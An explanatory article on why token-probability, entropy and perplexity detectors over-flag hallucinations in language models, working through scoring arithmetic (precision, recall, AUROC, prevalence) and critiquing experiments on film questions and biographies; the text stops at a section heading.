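# Why token-probability and perplexity signals over-flag hallucinations in large language models

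## What the signals measure and how a hallucination flag is scored

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, estimating at each step which piece is likely to come next. Such models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the document the model was meant to use. Checking every statement by hand or against a database is slow and expensive, so many detectors use the probabilities the model already computed for the words it wrote. If the probability is low, the detector flags the answer as a likely hallucination. In several experiments, these flags catch most of the hallucinations, but most of the flagged answers are correct. Explaining why requires the formulas for the signals and some arithmetic about how they are scored.

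### Why a low probability looks like a guess

The pieces are called tokens, and a token is a word or part of a word. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token; sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it sometimes writes a less probable one. The chosen token joins the text and the calculation starts again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

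$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. Nothing in the product refers to truth. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, keep the likelihood of a text apart from the probability that its answer is correct, and point out that an answer token can be very likely given a faulty line of reasoning before it.

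The argument for using likelihood anyway is that models tend to be more certain about facts they saw often in training. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. Lionel Messi probably appears many times in the training text, so after "Lionel Messi is a" the model can put a high probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", the distribution over professions is flat, so whichever one the model writes is likely to be wrong.

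In that argument, ignorance leads to a flat distribution, but a detector has to infer ignorance from flatness. This inference is weaker because a distribution can also be flat for harmless reasons. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) splits the uncertainty at a position into two parts: probability spread among words that suit the input, and probability given to words that do not. Only the second part bears directly on hallucination, and the split does not imply a steady relation between total uncertainty and the risk of hallucination. For example, if a sentence could equally well open with "She", "The author" or a surname, its first token is uncertain even though no fact is in doubt.

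### Five signals for one invented answer

Suppose someone asks where a certain novelist was born, and the model answers "She was born in Leeds". To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, we assume the model has only two or three possible tokens at each position.

| Token written | Its probability | Competitors | Top-choice probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.90 | The 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
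| was | 0.95 | grew 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| born | 0.80 | raised 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| in | 0.99 | near 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Leeds | 0.30 | London 0.50, York 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.03 |

At the last position sampling happened to pick the model's second choice.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens written:

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)$$

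The average here is 0.319 and the perplexity 1.38. A perplexity of 1 would mean that every token had probability 1.

Token confidence averages the probability of the model's top choice at each step, whether or not the model wrote that token. Maximum token probability is the single highest probability anywhere in the answer. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, define the two as

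$$\text{TokenConf} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_v P(v \mid x, y_{<i}), \qquad \text{MaxTokenProb} = \max_i \max_v P(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

with $v$ running over the vocabulary. For the invented answer they come to 0.83 and 0.99. The 0.99 belongs to the word "in".

Minimum token probability goes to the other end of the scale:

$$\text{MinTokenProb} = \min_i P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

This gives 0.30, from "Leeds". The idea is that "a single low-confidence token may indicate an unreliable generation" (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, *Functional Entropy*, 2026).

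Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at position $i$:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \log P(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads across more tokens. Using natural logarithms, the mean entropy over the five positions is 0.42 and the largest value is 1.03.

If sampling picks "London" instead, perplexity drops to 1.24 and the minimum rises to 0.50. Token confidence, maximum token probability and entropy don't change, because they depend on the distributions and not on which token is drawn. Those three signals therefore give both answers the same score, even though at most one of the cities can be her birthplace. Perplexity gives London the better score whether or not she was born there.

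Averaging also dilutes the signal from an uncertain token. Only the last token carries the fact in question, and its perplexity alone would be 1/0.30, or 3.33. Including the four easy words lowers the perplexity to 1.38. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) avoids this by computing perplexity and entropy for each token.

### One name, several quantities

Papers use these names inconsistently, especially "maximum". Li and colleagues use it for the most confident token in the answer. In *HD-NDEs* (2025), "MaxProb" is the largest value of $-\log p$ in a sentence, which picks out the least likely token. Bouchard and colleagues pick out that same token by taking a minimum. Comparing the two "maximum probability" results would therefore mean comparing the most likely token, such as "in", with the least likely, such as "Leeds". "AvgProb" in *VIB-Probe* (2026)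 is also a negative log-probability, averaged over tokens, so a higher AvgProb means less probable text.

MSP usually stands for maximum sequence probability, a score for the whole answer, but papers compute it differently. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) uses one minus the product of the token probabilities, which is 0.80 for the invented answer, while *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the negative logarithm of that product, which is 1.59. A single score can also have several names. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) lists "mean log confidence", "average trace confidence" and "self-certainty" as names for one score, computed from the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

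Entropy scores differ mainly in how many candidate tokens and positions they cover. Manakul and colleagues had access to only the five most likely tokens when they computed entropy for GPT-3. Bouchard and colleagues rescale the top few probabilities to sum to 1, compute the entropy and reverse the scale so that a high value means confidence. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does something similar with the top 100 tokens, but only at the first token with real content. Semantic entropy is a different measurement. Pesaranghader and Li describe it in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) as sampling several answers to the same prompt, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups.

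Some of the variation makes no practical difference. Average negative log-probability, its exponential (perplexity) and the geometric mean of the token probabilities (0.73 here, or one divided by 1.38) rank any set of answers in the same order of suspicion, so a threshold on one always has an equivalent threshold on the others.

### From a score to a flag

A detector flags an answer when the answer's score passes a chosen threshold, for example when its perplexity is above 2. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the detector catches at least as many hallucinations as before but also wrongly flags at least as many correct answers.

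A single threshold may also treat short and long answers differently. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on translation, summarisation and school mathematics. Perplexity and mean token entropy fell as outputs grew longer, although both formulas divide by length. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so on that task changes in quality explained little of the drop.

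Take 1,000 invented answers, of which 150 are hallucinated and 850 correct, and sort them by perplexity.

| Perplexity | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| above 3 | 60 | 85 |
| 2 to 3 | 60 | 255 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 24 | 340 |
| below 1.5 | 6 | 170 |
| all | 150 | 850 |

With the threshold at 2, the detector flags 460 answers. Of these, 120 are hallucinated (true positives) and 340 are correct (false positives). It misses 30 hallucinations and rightly passes 510 correct answers. Then:

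- Precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, is 120/460, or 26%.
- Recall, the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, is 120/150, or 80%.
- The false positive rate, the share of correct answers that it flags, is 340/850, or 40%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is $2PR/(P+R)$, or 0.39.

This is over-flagging in its usual form: four hallucinations in five caught, and nearly three flags in four wrong. (Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 63%. A detector that never flagged anything would reach 85%, which is why few people use accuracy for this.)

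Other thresholds give other figures from the same scores.

| Flag if perplexity is | Flags | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 3 | 145 | 40% | 10% | 41% | 0.41 |
| above 2 | 460 | 80% | 40% | 26% | 0.39 |
| above 1.5 | 824 | 96% | 80% | 17% | 0.30 |
| anything | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 15% | 0.26 |

The result in the bottom row requires no signal, so high recall alone is not evidence that a score works. The top two rows have almost the same F1, but one has 85 false alarms and the other has 340. This matters because researchers often use F1 to choose the threshold. Li and colleagues, for example, tried 50 values between 0.1 and 0.9 and kept the one with the highest F1. With this method, a small change in the data could shift the choice from a threshold that produces few false alarms to one that produces many.

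AUROC and AUPRC avoid the choice by covering all thresholds at once. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn hallucinated answer scores as more suspect than a randomly drawn correct one, with ties counting half. In the example, 40% of the hallucinated answers have a perplexity above 3. Each of those outranks 90% of the correct answers and ties with the other 10%, which makes 0.95. The lower bands work out at 0.75, 0.40 and 0.10 in the same way, so

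$$\text{AUROC} = 0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.75 + 0.16 \times 0.40 + 0.04 \times 0.10 = 0.75$$

against 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The simplest way to compute it is to walk down the bands and weight the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there:

$$\text{AUPRC} = 0.40 \times 0.414 + 0.40 \times 0.261 + 0.16 \times 0.175 + 0.04 \times 0.150 = 0.30$$

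Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, explain that the curve bends between its known points, and following the bend gives 0.33. Either figure looks poor beside an AUROC of 0.75, but guessing would score only 0.15 here, because the AUPRC of a random score equals the prevalence, the share of all answers that are hallucinated. A high baseline can also make a result look better than it is. In a test by Manakul and colleagues, token probabilities reached an AUPRC of 83% for finding sentences with errors, but guessing would have scored 73%, because 73% of the sentences contained errors.

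Researchers disagree about whether to trust AUROC or AUPRC. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for precision and recall when one class is rare, because a high AUROC can hide many false alarms. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this as a general rule. They prove that correcting any neighbouring pair of misranked items improves AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC improves more if the pair is near the top of the list. They argue that the choice should depend on the intended use rather than on rarity alone. Someone who can check only the 50 most suspect answers, for example, has good reason to care about the top of the list. Neither measure gives the precision at the threshold a user sets.

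### Precision depends on how common hallucinations are

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate. Out of $N$ answers, $\pi N$ are hallucinated and the detector flags $R \pi N$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ are correct and it flags $F(1-\pi)N$ of those. Dividing the rightly flagged answers by all flagged answers cancels $N$:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi + F\,(1-\pi)}$$

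Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) derive the same expression from Bayes' theorem in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*. Recall is calculated only over hallucinated answers and the false positive rate only over correct ones, so neither changes with the proportion of answers that are hallucinated. Precision does change, because it is calculated over flagged answers from both groups.

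Here is the detector from the example, with its threshold still at 2, on three sets of 1,000 answers.

| Prevalence | Hallucinations caught | Correct answers flagged | Precision | F1 | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 380 of 950 | 10% | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 15% | 120 of 150 | 340 of 850 | 26% | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 67% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

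Every row has the same signal, threshold, recall (80%) and false positive rate (40%). A paper would describe this detector as usable if it reported the bottom row, but as a nuisance if it reported the top row.

The formula is easier to reason with as odds:

$$\frac{\text{Precision}}{1-\text{Precision}} = \frac{R}{F} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A flag multiplies the odds of hallucination by $R/F$, which is 2 for this detector. For half of its flags to be correct at a prevalence of 15%, the multiplier must reach 85/15, or 5.7. With recall at 80%, that requires a false positive rate of 14% or less. At a prevalence of 5%, the limit is about 4%. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) shows that, with one positive for every hundred negatives, even a detector that catches every positive and wrongly flags 1% of the negatives has a precision of only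 0.5.

This dependence also makes comparing detectors across datasets risky. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, shows how to convert a whole precision-recall curve from one class ratio to another. Brabec and colleagues plot pairs of classifiers whose ranking on F1 and AUPRC reverses as prevalence changes. These conversions assume that only the class ratio changes. If hallucinations are more common because the questions are harder, correct answers may also have higher perplexity, which would change the false positive rate.

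### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between a stated probability and an observed frequency. Of the answers to which a system gives a 70% chance of being correct, about 70% should be correct. Ma and colleagues write perfect calibration as $P(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p$ for every confidence value $p$. The usual measure of departure from it is expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers. A bin with a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75 has a gap of 0.17. Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. Squaring every confidence score preserves the order of the answers, and therefore the AUROC, but changes a stated 70% to 49%. Whether raw token probabilities are calibrated for truth is an empirical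 question. Perplexity starts at 1 and has no upper limit, so it must be mapped to a probability before its calibration can be assessed.

### What counts as a hallucination

Every count above depends on labelling each answer as hallucinated or not, and "hallucination" covers two kinds of fault. In early work on generated text, the word mostly meant content that the source did not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how it widened to include false statements about the world, with or without a source. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalise the two criteria in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or one that is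 specific, checkable and untrue.

The criteria give different labels to correct answers that add extra detail. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "Paris, which lies on the Seine". The addition is true but isn't in the reference, so the answer is hallucinated under a strict faithfulness label and correct under a factual one. Flagging it therefore raises precision under the faithfulness label and lowers it under the factual label.

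Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to narrow the term "hallucination" to errors that a model states with confidence. A wrong answer that begins "I am not sure, but maybe" would then not count. They examined papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% define the word as a confident or plausible error.

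## Movie questions answered from a knowledge graph

Li and colleagues tested perplexity, token confidence and maximum token probability (the last two as defined above) on questions about films. On one model, their perplexity detector caught 93% of the hallucinations, but 85% of its flags were wrong. The other figures in the same table suggest that the detector reached 93% by flagging nearly every answer, and that perplexity had almost no information in it, rather than being a useful signal with too low a threshold.

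### The questions, the facts and the labels

The questions come from MetaQA, a dataset of more than 400,000 questions about films that Zhang, Dai and colleagues built in *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (2017). The answers are in a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple made up of two things and the relation between them, such as "Conspiracy, release_year, 2001". A one-hop question needs only one triple. For example, *KG-GPT* (2023) includes a question about what type of film *Six Shooter* is, and the triple that answers it gives the genre as "Short".

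Li and colleagues used only one-hop questions. For each question they put 20 triples into the prompt and told the model to return just the answers, each with the prefix "ans:". To choose the triples, they found the shortest path through the graph from the film or person in the question to the correct answer, kept the triples on that path and filled the remaining places with neighbouring facts. The prompt should therefore almost always have contained the fact the model needed, which makes the task closer to copying than to recall. A deployed system can't choose triples this way because the correct answer isn't available in advance.

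Two small open models answered the questions: Llama-2-7B from Meta and Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba. An answer counted as truthful if it matched the reference answer exactly, or if its word-overlap F1 with the reference was at least 0.3. Every other answer counted as a hallucination. (For the data that trained their own detector, Li and colleagues mention only exact match.)

MetaQA's reference answers are unreliable. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked 60 of them by hand and judged only 20% factually correct, though they report 25% elsewhere in the paper. Their sample came from the whole test set, so one-hop answers may be more accurate than that. The errors also probably affect Li and colleagues' labels less, because the model read its facts from the same graph. If the model copies a wrong release year from the graph, its answer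 counts as truthful, which is the right label for faithfulness to the source.

### The scores

| Model | Signal | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Perplexity | 0.458 | 0.148 | 0.931 | 0.256 |
| Llama-2-7B | Token confidence | 0.502 | 0.132 | 0.425 | 0.202 |
| Llama-2-7B | Maximum token probability | 0.500 | 0.132 | 0.440 | 0.296 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 0.494 | 0.060 | 0.548 | 0.109 |
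| Qwen2.5-7B | Token confidence | 0.497 | 0.061 | 0.516 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maximum token probability | 0.442 | 0.071 | 0.750 | 0.130 |

No AUROC here is meaningfully above 0.5, the value for random guessing. Li and colleagues interpret the high recall and low precision in the Llama-2 perplexity row as "a tendency to over-predict hallucinations". This is correct, but it doesn't explain why a detector that ranks answers no better than chance has a recall of 93%.

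### What flagging at random looks like

Suppose a detector flags a share $s$ of all answers without any regard to whether they are true. It then flags the same share of the hallucinated answers and of the correct ones, so recall and the false positive rate both equal $s$. With prevalence $\pi$, the precision formula becomes

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + s\,(1-\pi)} = \pi, \qquad \text{Recall} = s$$

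Precision equals the prevalence no matter how many answers the detector flags, and recall equals the share it flags, $s$. Flagging everything, as in the last row of the earlier threshold table, is the case $s = 1$. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes it as a baseline.

To see how close the perplexity detector comes to this, we need the prevalence and the share of answers it flagged. The printed figures are enough to infer both. Besides the F1 for hallucinated answers, Li and colleagues report a macro F1, which is the plain average of that figure and the F1 for correct answers. For perplexity on Llama-2 the macro F1 is 0.2126, so the F1 for correct answers is 2 × 0.2126 − 0.2560, or 0.169. The rest is easiest to count per hallucinated answer:

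- A recall of 0.931 means 0.931 caught and 0.069 missed.
- A precision of 0.1484 means 0.931/0.1484, or 6.27 flags, of which 5.34 fall on correct answers.
- If $t$ is the number of correct answers that the detector passes, the F1 for correct answers is $2t/(2t + 5.34 + 0.07)$. Setting this to 0.169 gives $t = 0.55$.

There are therefore 1 + 5.34 + 0.55 = 6.89 answers for each hallucinated one. This means 14.5% of the answers (1/6.89) were hallucinated, while the detector flagged 91% (6.27/6.89).

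Out of 1,000 such answers, 145 are hallucinated. The detector flags 910, and 135 of those flags are right. Flagging 910 answers at random would catch 132 hallucinations on average.

The same calculation works for the other rows.

| Model and signal | Inferred prevalence | Precision | Inferred share flagged | Recall | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, perplexity | 14.5% | 14.8% | 91% | 93% | 0.253 |
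| Llama-2, token confidence | 12.9% | 13.2% | 41% | 42% | 0.228 |
| Llama-2, maximum token probability | 12.9% | 13.2% | 43% | 44% | 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5, perplexity | 6.2% | 6.0% | 56% | 55% | 0.117 |
| Qwen2.5, token confidence | 6.2% | 6.1% | 53% | 52% | 0.117 |
| Qwen2.5, maximum token probability | 8.0% | 7.1% | 85% | 75% | 0.148 |

In five rows, precision is within half a percentage point of the prevalence, and recall is within about two points of the share flagged. The exception is maximum token probability on Qwen2.5, which did worse than random flagging. Perplexity on Llama-2 has an F1 of 0.256, against 0.253 for flagging everything, and the other five detectors score below that trivial alternative. (For maximum token probability on Llama-2, I use an F1 of 0.203 in place of the printed 0.296, for reasons given below.)

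These prevalences are inferences from rounded numbers, and they don't all agree. If the printed figures are right, the rows can't all describe the same set of answers. Two of the Qwen2.5 rows fit a test set of 500 answers with 31 hallucinations very closely, while the third needs a prevalence of 8%. With so few hallucinations, the scores are also noisy. For a worthless signal, the standard error of AUROC is approximately

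$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers. For 31 and 469 it comes to 0.054, so this experiment could easily miss a weak signal on Qwen2.5.

Noise might also account for the AUROC of 0.458 on Llama-2, which means that correct answers tended to look slightly more suspect than hallucinated ones. If that test set had 1,000 answers, 0.458 would be 1.6 standard errors below 0.5. Answer length is another possible cause. Vashurin and colleagues found that perplexity fell as outputs grew longer, so if the hallucinated answers were long lists, they would tend to get low perplexities. Li and colleagues did not test this.

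### One confident token settles the maximum

A single near-certain token makes the maximum token probability high, however low the others are. Suppose an answer has eight tokens, and each independently has a 50% chance of having a top-choice probability above 0.95. The chance that at least one of them passes 0.95 is $1 - 0.5^8$, or 99.6%. Near-certain tokens were probably even more common in this experiment. The prompt required the prefix "ans:", and the colon is nearly certain once the model has written "ans". If the prompt contains the title *The Red Baron* and the model has written "The Red", the next word is nearly certain to be "Baron", even if that film is the wrong answer.

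Li and colleagues also capped the score at 0.95, so every answer with a token above that level gets the same score. These ties may partly explain why the reported AUROC for Llama-2 is 0.5000, since AUROC is exactly 0.5 when all answers tie. A complete tie can't be the whole explanation, because a threshold on identical scores would flag all the answers or none, and this detector flagged about 43%.

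It is unclear which end of the scale should count as suspect. Li and colleagues treat low token confidence as a warning, but they suggest that a high maximum may indicate "overconfident hallucinations".

The printed F1 for this signal on Llama-2 is wrong, or else its precision or recall is. A precision of 0.1322 and a recall of 0.4404 give

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.1322 \times 0.4404}{0.1322 + 0.4404} = 0.203$$

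and the table has 0.296. At that precision, even perfect recall would give only 0.23. The macro F1 in the same row fits 0.203 and a prevalence of 12.9%, the same prevalence as in the token-confidence row, so the 0.296 is probably a slip. It isn't a harmless one, since 0.296 would make maximum token probability the best of the six baselines on Llama-2 by F1. (The row for a baseline that looks for contradictions has a similar mismatch, which a recall of 0.85 in place of the printed 0.37 would repair.)

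### How Li and colleagues computed the scores

An AUROC near 0.5 could mean that the model's probabilities were unrelated to whether its answers were right, or that the calculation failed to capture those probabilities properly. Appendix B of the paper gives some reason to suspect the calculation.

The perplexity formula given earlier conditions each token on the prompt $x$ and the answer so far, but the appendix formulas for all three signals leave out $x$. This may be shorthand, but the description of the code also leaves it unclear whether the prompt was included. Li and colleagues computed perplexity from the model's standard training loss, with the input tokens as their own labels, which averages over every input token. If the input was the answer alone, the model scored a film title without the question or the facts, and the perplexity mainly measured how familiar the title was. If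 the input included the prompt, the tokens in the 20 triples would far outnumber those in the answer, and the average would mostly describe the triples. In either case, the score is not the perplexity of the answer given the prompt. The first case is more likely because the appendix lists a maximum length of 64 tokens, which is too short for 20 triples.

How the score is turned into a flag also matters. Li and colleagues standardised the logarithm of the perplexity and used it to train a logistic regression, a simple model that here converts one number into a probability of hallucination. They weighted the training so that the two classes counted equally. If the score is uninformative, such a model gives every answer a probability close to 0.5, so moving the threshold slightly across 0.5 switches from flagging nearly everything to flagging nearly nothing. Li and colleagues' search for the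 highest F1 would then end at flagging everything, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

This fits the Llama-2 perplexity row well but token confidence badly, because flagging everything would have raised token confidence's F1 from 0.202 to 0.228. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues used cross-validation, where a threshold chosen on one part of the data may do worse on another.

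### Other graph questions, where perplexity does better

Perplexity can help detect hallucinations in answers to knowledge-graph questions. In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, which is the same size and generation as one of the two models Li and colleagues used. They combined three retrieval systems with three sets of questions to make nine test sets. Two people labelled each response, and a third settled disagreements. A response counted as hallucinated if the facts contradicted or did not support at least one of its statements, and about 30% of responses met this definition. Perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.76 across the nine sets, with a mean of 0.68.

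The two experiments differ in several ways. Zhu and colleagues used retrieval systems that had to find the relevant facts without knowing the answer, so the model may sometimes have had to guess. The model's responses included reasoning before the final answer, and people labelled them. Neither experiment varies these factors one at a time, so it's hard to say which of them explains the difference in results, or whether the main cause is how Li and colleagues calculated perplexity.

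Zhu and colleagues also used a different threshold rule, which maximised the geometric mean of recall and one minus the false positive rate. Flagging every response scores zero on this measure, so the rule can't lead to that outcome, whereas an F1 search can. Perplexity's accuracy still averaged only 64% across the nine sets, compared with about 70% for never flagging. If the detector was equally accurate on hallucinated and correct responses, then at a prevalence of 30% only about 43% of its flags would have been correct. The detector would therefore have over-flagged, even though perplexity was somewhat informative, since only 30% of random flags would have been correct.

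Putting facts in the prompt may weaken the signal. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) measured the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B-chat with and without a document in the prompt. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up material and adds it to the prompt.) They used predictive entropy, which averages the negative log-probability of ten sampled answers. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it was 1.29 with no document, 1.11 with an irrelevant one and 0.34 with a relevant one. Uncertainty fell even with the irrelevant document, which gave the model no better grounds for its answer. Average uncertainty also fell when the model kept an answer that the retrieved document contradicted, although it should have risen.

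If the prompt lowers uncertainty for wrong answers as well as right ones, a detector has a smaller difference to use. But this effect does not seem large enough to explain Li and colleagues' result. With retrieved documents in the prompt, predictive entropy still reached an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.68 on the three question sets that Soudani and colleagues used.

Li and colleagues' experiment also had an unusually low share of hallucinated answers for graph questions. Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *KG-Guard*, retrieved facts by starting from the entities in the question, without using the correct answers, and labelled each returned answer separately. Excluding cases where the model declined to answer, 49% of the returned answers were wrong on WebQSP, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, and 72% were wrong on a harder set derived from it. A detector that flagged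 every answer would therefore have a precision of 49% or 72% on these sets, compared with about 15% on Li and colleagues' film questions.

### Li and colleagues' own detector

Li and colleagues proposed a detector, Graph Grounding and Alignment (GGA), that doesn't use token probabilities. Its two main features are the path reliance degree, which measures how much of the model's attention goes to the triples on the shortest path between question and answer, and the semantic alignment score, which measures how closely the model's internal representations match the triples in the prompt. In an analysis of 5,000 answers, the hallucination rate was 5% when path reliance was low and alignment was high, and 22% when both were low.

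On Llama-2, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.834, with a precision of 0.563 and a recall of 0.517. On Qwen2.5, the figures were 0.853, 0.397 and 0.548. The detector caught far fewer hallucinations than perplexity did on Llama-2, but it also flagged far fewer answers. Its macro F1 there implies that it flagged only about 7%.

That row also implies a prevalence of about 7%, roughly half that of the confidence rows, which puts the detector at a disadvantage because precision falls as prevalence falls. At a prevalence of 12.9%, the same recall and false positive rate would give it a precision of about 71%. In other respects the comparison favours the detector. Li and colleagues trained GGA on 30,000 examples, using many features and a flexible model built from decision trees, while each baseline was a logistic regression on one number.

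Most of the detector's advantage disappears without a third group of features, which Li and colleagues call surface cues. These include the output's length and repetitiveness, whether it has the "ans:" prefix, and how many commas and question marks it contains.

| Features | Llama-2 AUROC | Llama-2 recall | Qwen2.5 AUROC | Qwen2.5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path reliance only | 0.550 | 0.476 | 0.507 | 0.677 |
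| Semantic alignment only | 0.632 | 0.729 | 0.633 | 0.653 |
| Both | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.673 | 0.517 |
| Both, with surface cues | 0.833 | 0.522 | 0.851 | 0.530 |

Without the surface cues, AUROC on Llama-2 falls from 0.83 to 0.66. That is still much better than the three confidence signals, but below the 0.69 of a baseline that measures how far the answer's meaning is from that of another text. Li and colleagues identify this other text as the correct answer in the body of the paper but as the question in the appendix. On Qwen2.5, the two main features still beat every baseline.

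Surface cues can be legitimate evidence. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated responses tend to be longer, and that length alone often predicts hallucination as well as more sophisticated detectors do. But when labels are based on word overlap, length can also affect the label directly. Suppose the reference answer is one word and the model lists six one-word answers, including the right one. Scored over the whole list, precision is 1/6 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.29, just below the 0.3 threshold, and the answer is labeled a hallucination. A detector that counts commas could predict this label without any information on whether the model had used the facts.

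Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that AUROC is systematically distorted when a detector's scores and the errors in the labels depend on the same factor, and they find that this factor is often length. Li and colleagues did not test the surface cues alone in their comparison of feature sets, so it is unclear how much the two main features add to those cues.

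## Biographies checked entity by entity

Film questions have short answers, so a detector can score each answer as a whole. A biography mixes true and false details, and a single score can't show which are false. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) therefore scored each detail separately, in a paper first titled *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* and later published as *HalluEntity*. Token probability was somewhat informative in this experiment, unlike in the film one, but the detectors that relied on it alone still flagged most of the correct text.

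### How the labels were made

ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the 157 biographies for an earlier dataset called FActScore. In that dataset, each biography is split into short sentences with one fact each, which were checked against the person's Wikipedia page. GPT-4o then matched the checked facts to the words of the biography. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Lanny Flaherty is an American actor born on December 18, 1949. Wikipedia supports his nationality but not the date, so "American" counts as correct and "December 18, 1949" as hallucinated.

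Yeh and colleagues call each labelled unit an entity, even if it is a comma or a word like "is" or "in". Nearly all of these commas and minor words count as correct. Of the 18,785 entities, 15% are hallucinated, or about 18 of the 120 in an average biography.

This prevalence depends heavily on the choice of unit. In a sample passage that Yeh and colleagues gave GPT-4o as an example, 4 of the 29 entities (14%) are hallucinated. If only names, dates and nouns were counted, it would be 4 of 10. Precision rises with prevalence, so the same detector would appear much more precise if entities such as commas were excluded.

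Three runs of GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly on whether an entity was true, counting only entities that all three had marked off in the same way. Yeh and colleagues also checked the whole dataset by hand, mostly by comparing the labels with FActScore's verdicts. Where GPT-4o and FActScore disagreed, they searched the web and corrected the label if necessary. But FActScore relies on Wikipedia, which doesn't contain every true fact about a person, so some true details are probably still labeled as hallucinated.

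### The scoring models did not write the text

Yeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT's finished biographies to 17 open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, and computed the probability that each of these models, rather than ChatGPT, assigned to each token. The scores therefore measure how unlikely the text is under another model, not ChatGPT's confidence in it. If ChatGPT assigned a high probability to a correct but obscure birthplace and the scoring model assigned it a low one, the birthplace would look suspicious.

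Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* that this kind of substitution introduces a large discrepancy between the text and the scores. Yeh and colleagues tested this objection in the published version of the biography study. They had three open models write biographies, then compared each model's scores for its own text with those from six other models. The correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 for log-likelihood and from 0.80 to 0.98 for entropy.

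These correlations are high, but they don't prove that the substitute's scores can replace the writer's. None of the three writers was ChatGPT, and two models can assign similar probabilities to easy words such as "was born in" but different probabilities to the birthplace itself. A more direct test would compare how well each set of scores detects hallucinations.

### Five scores

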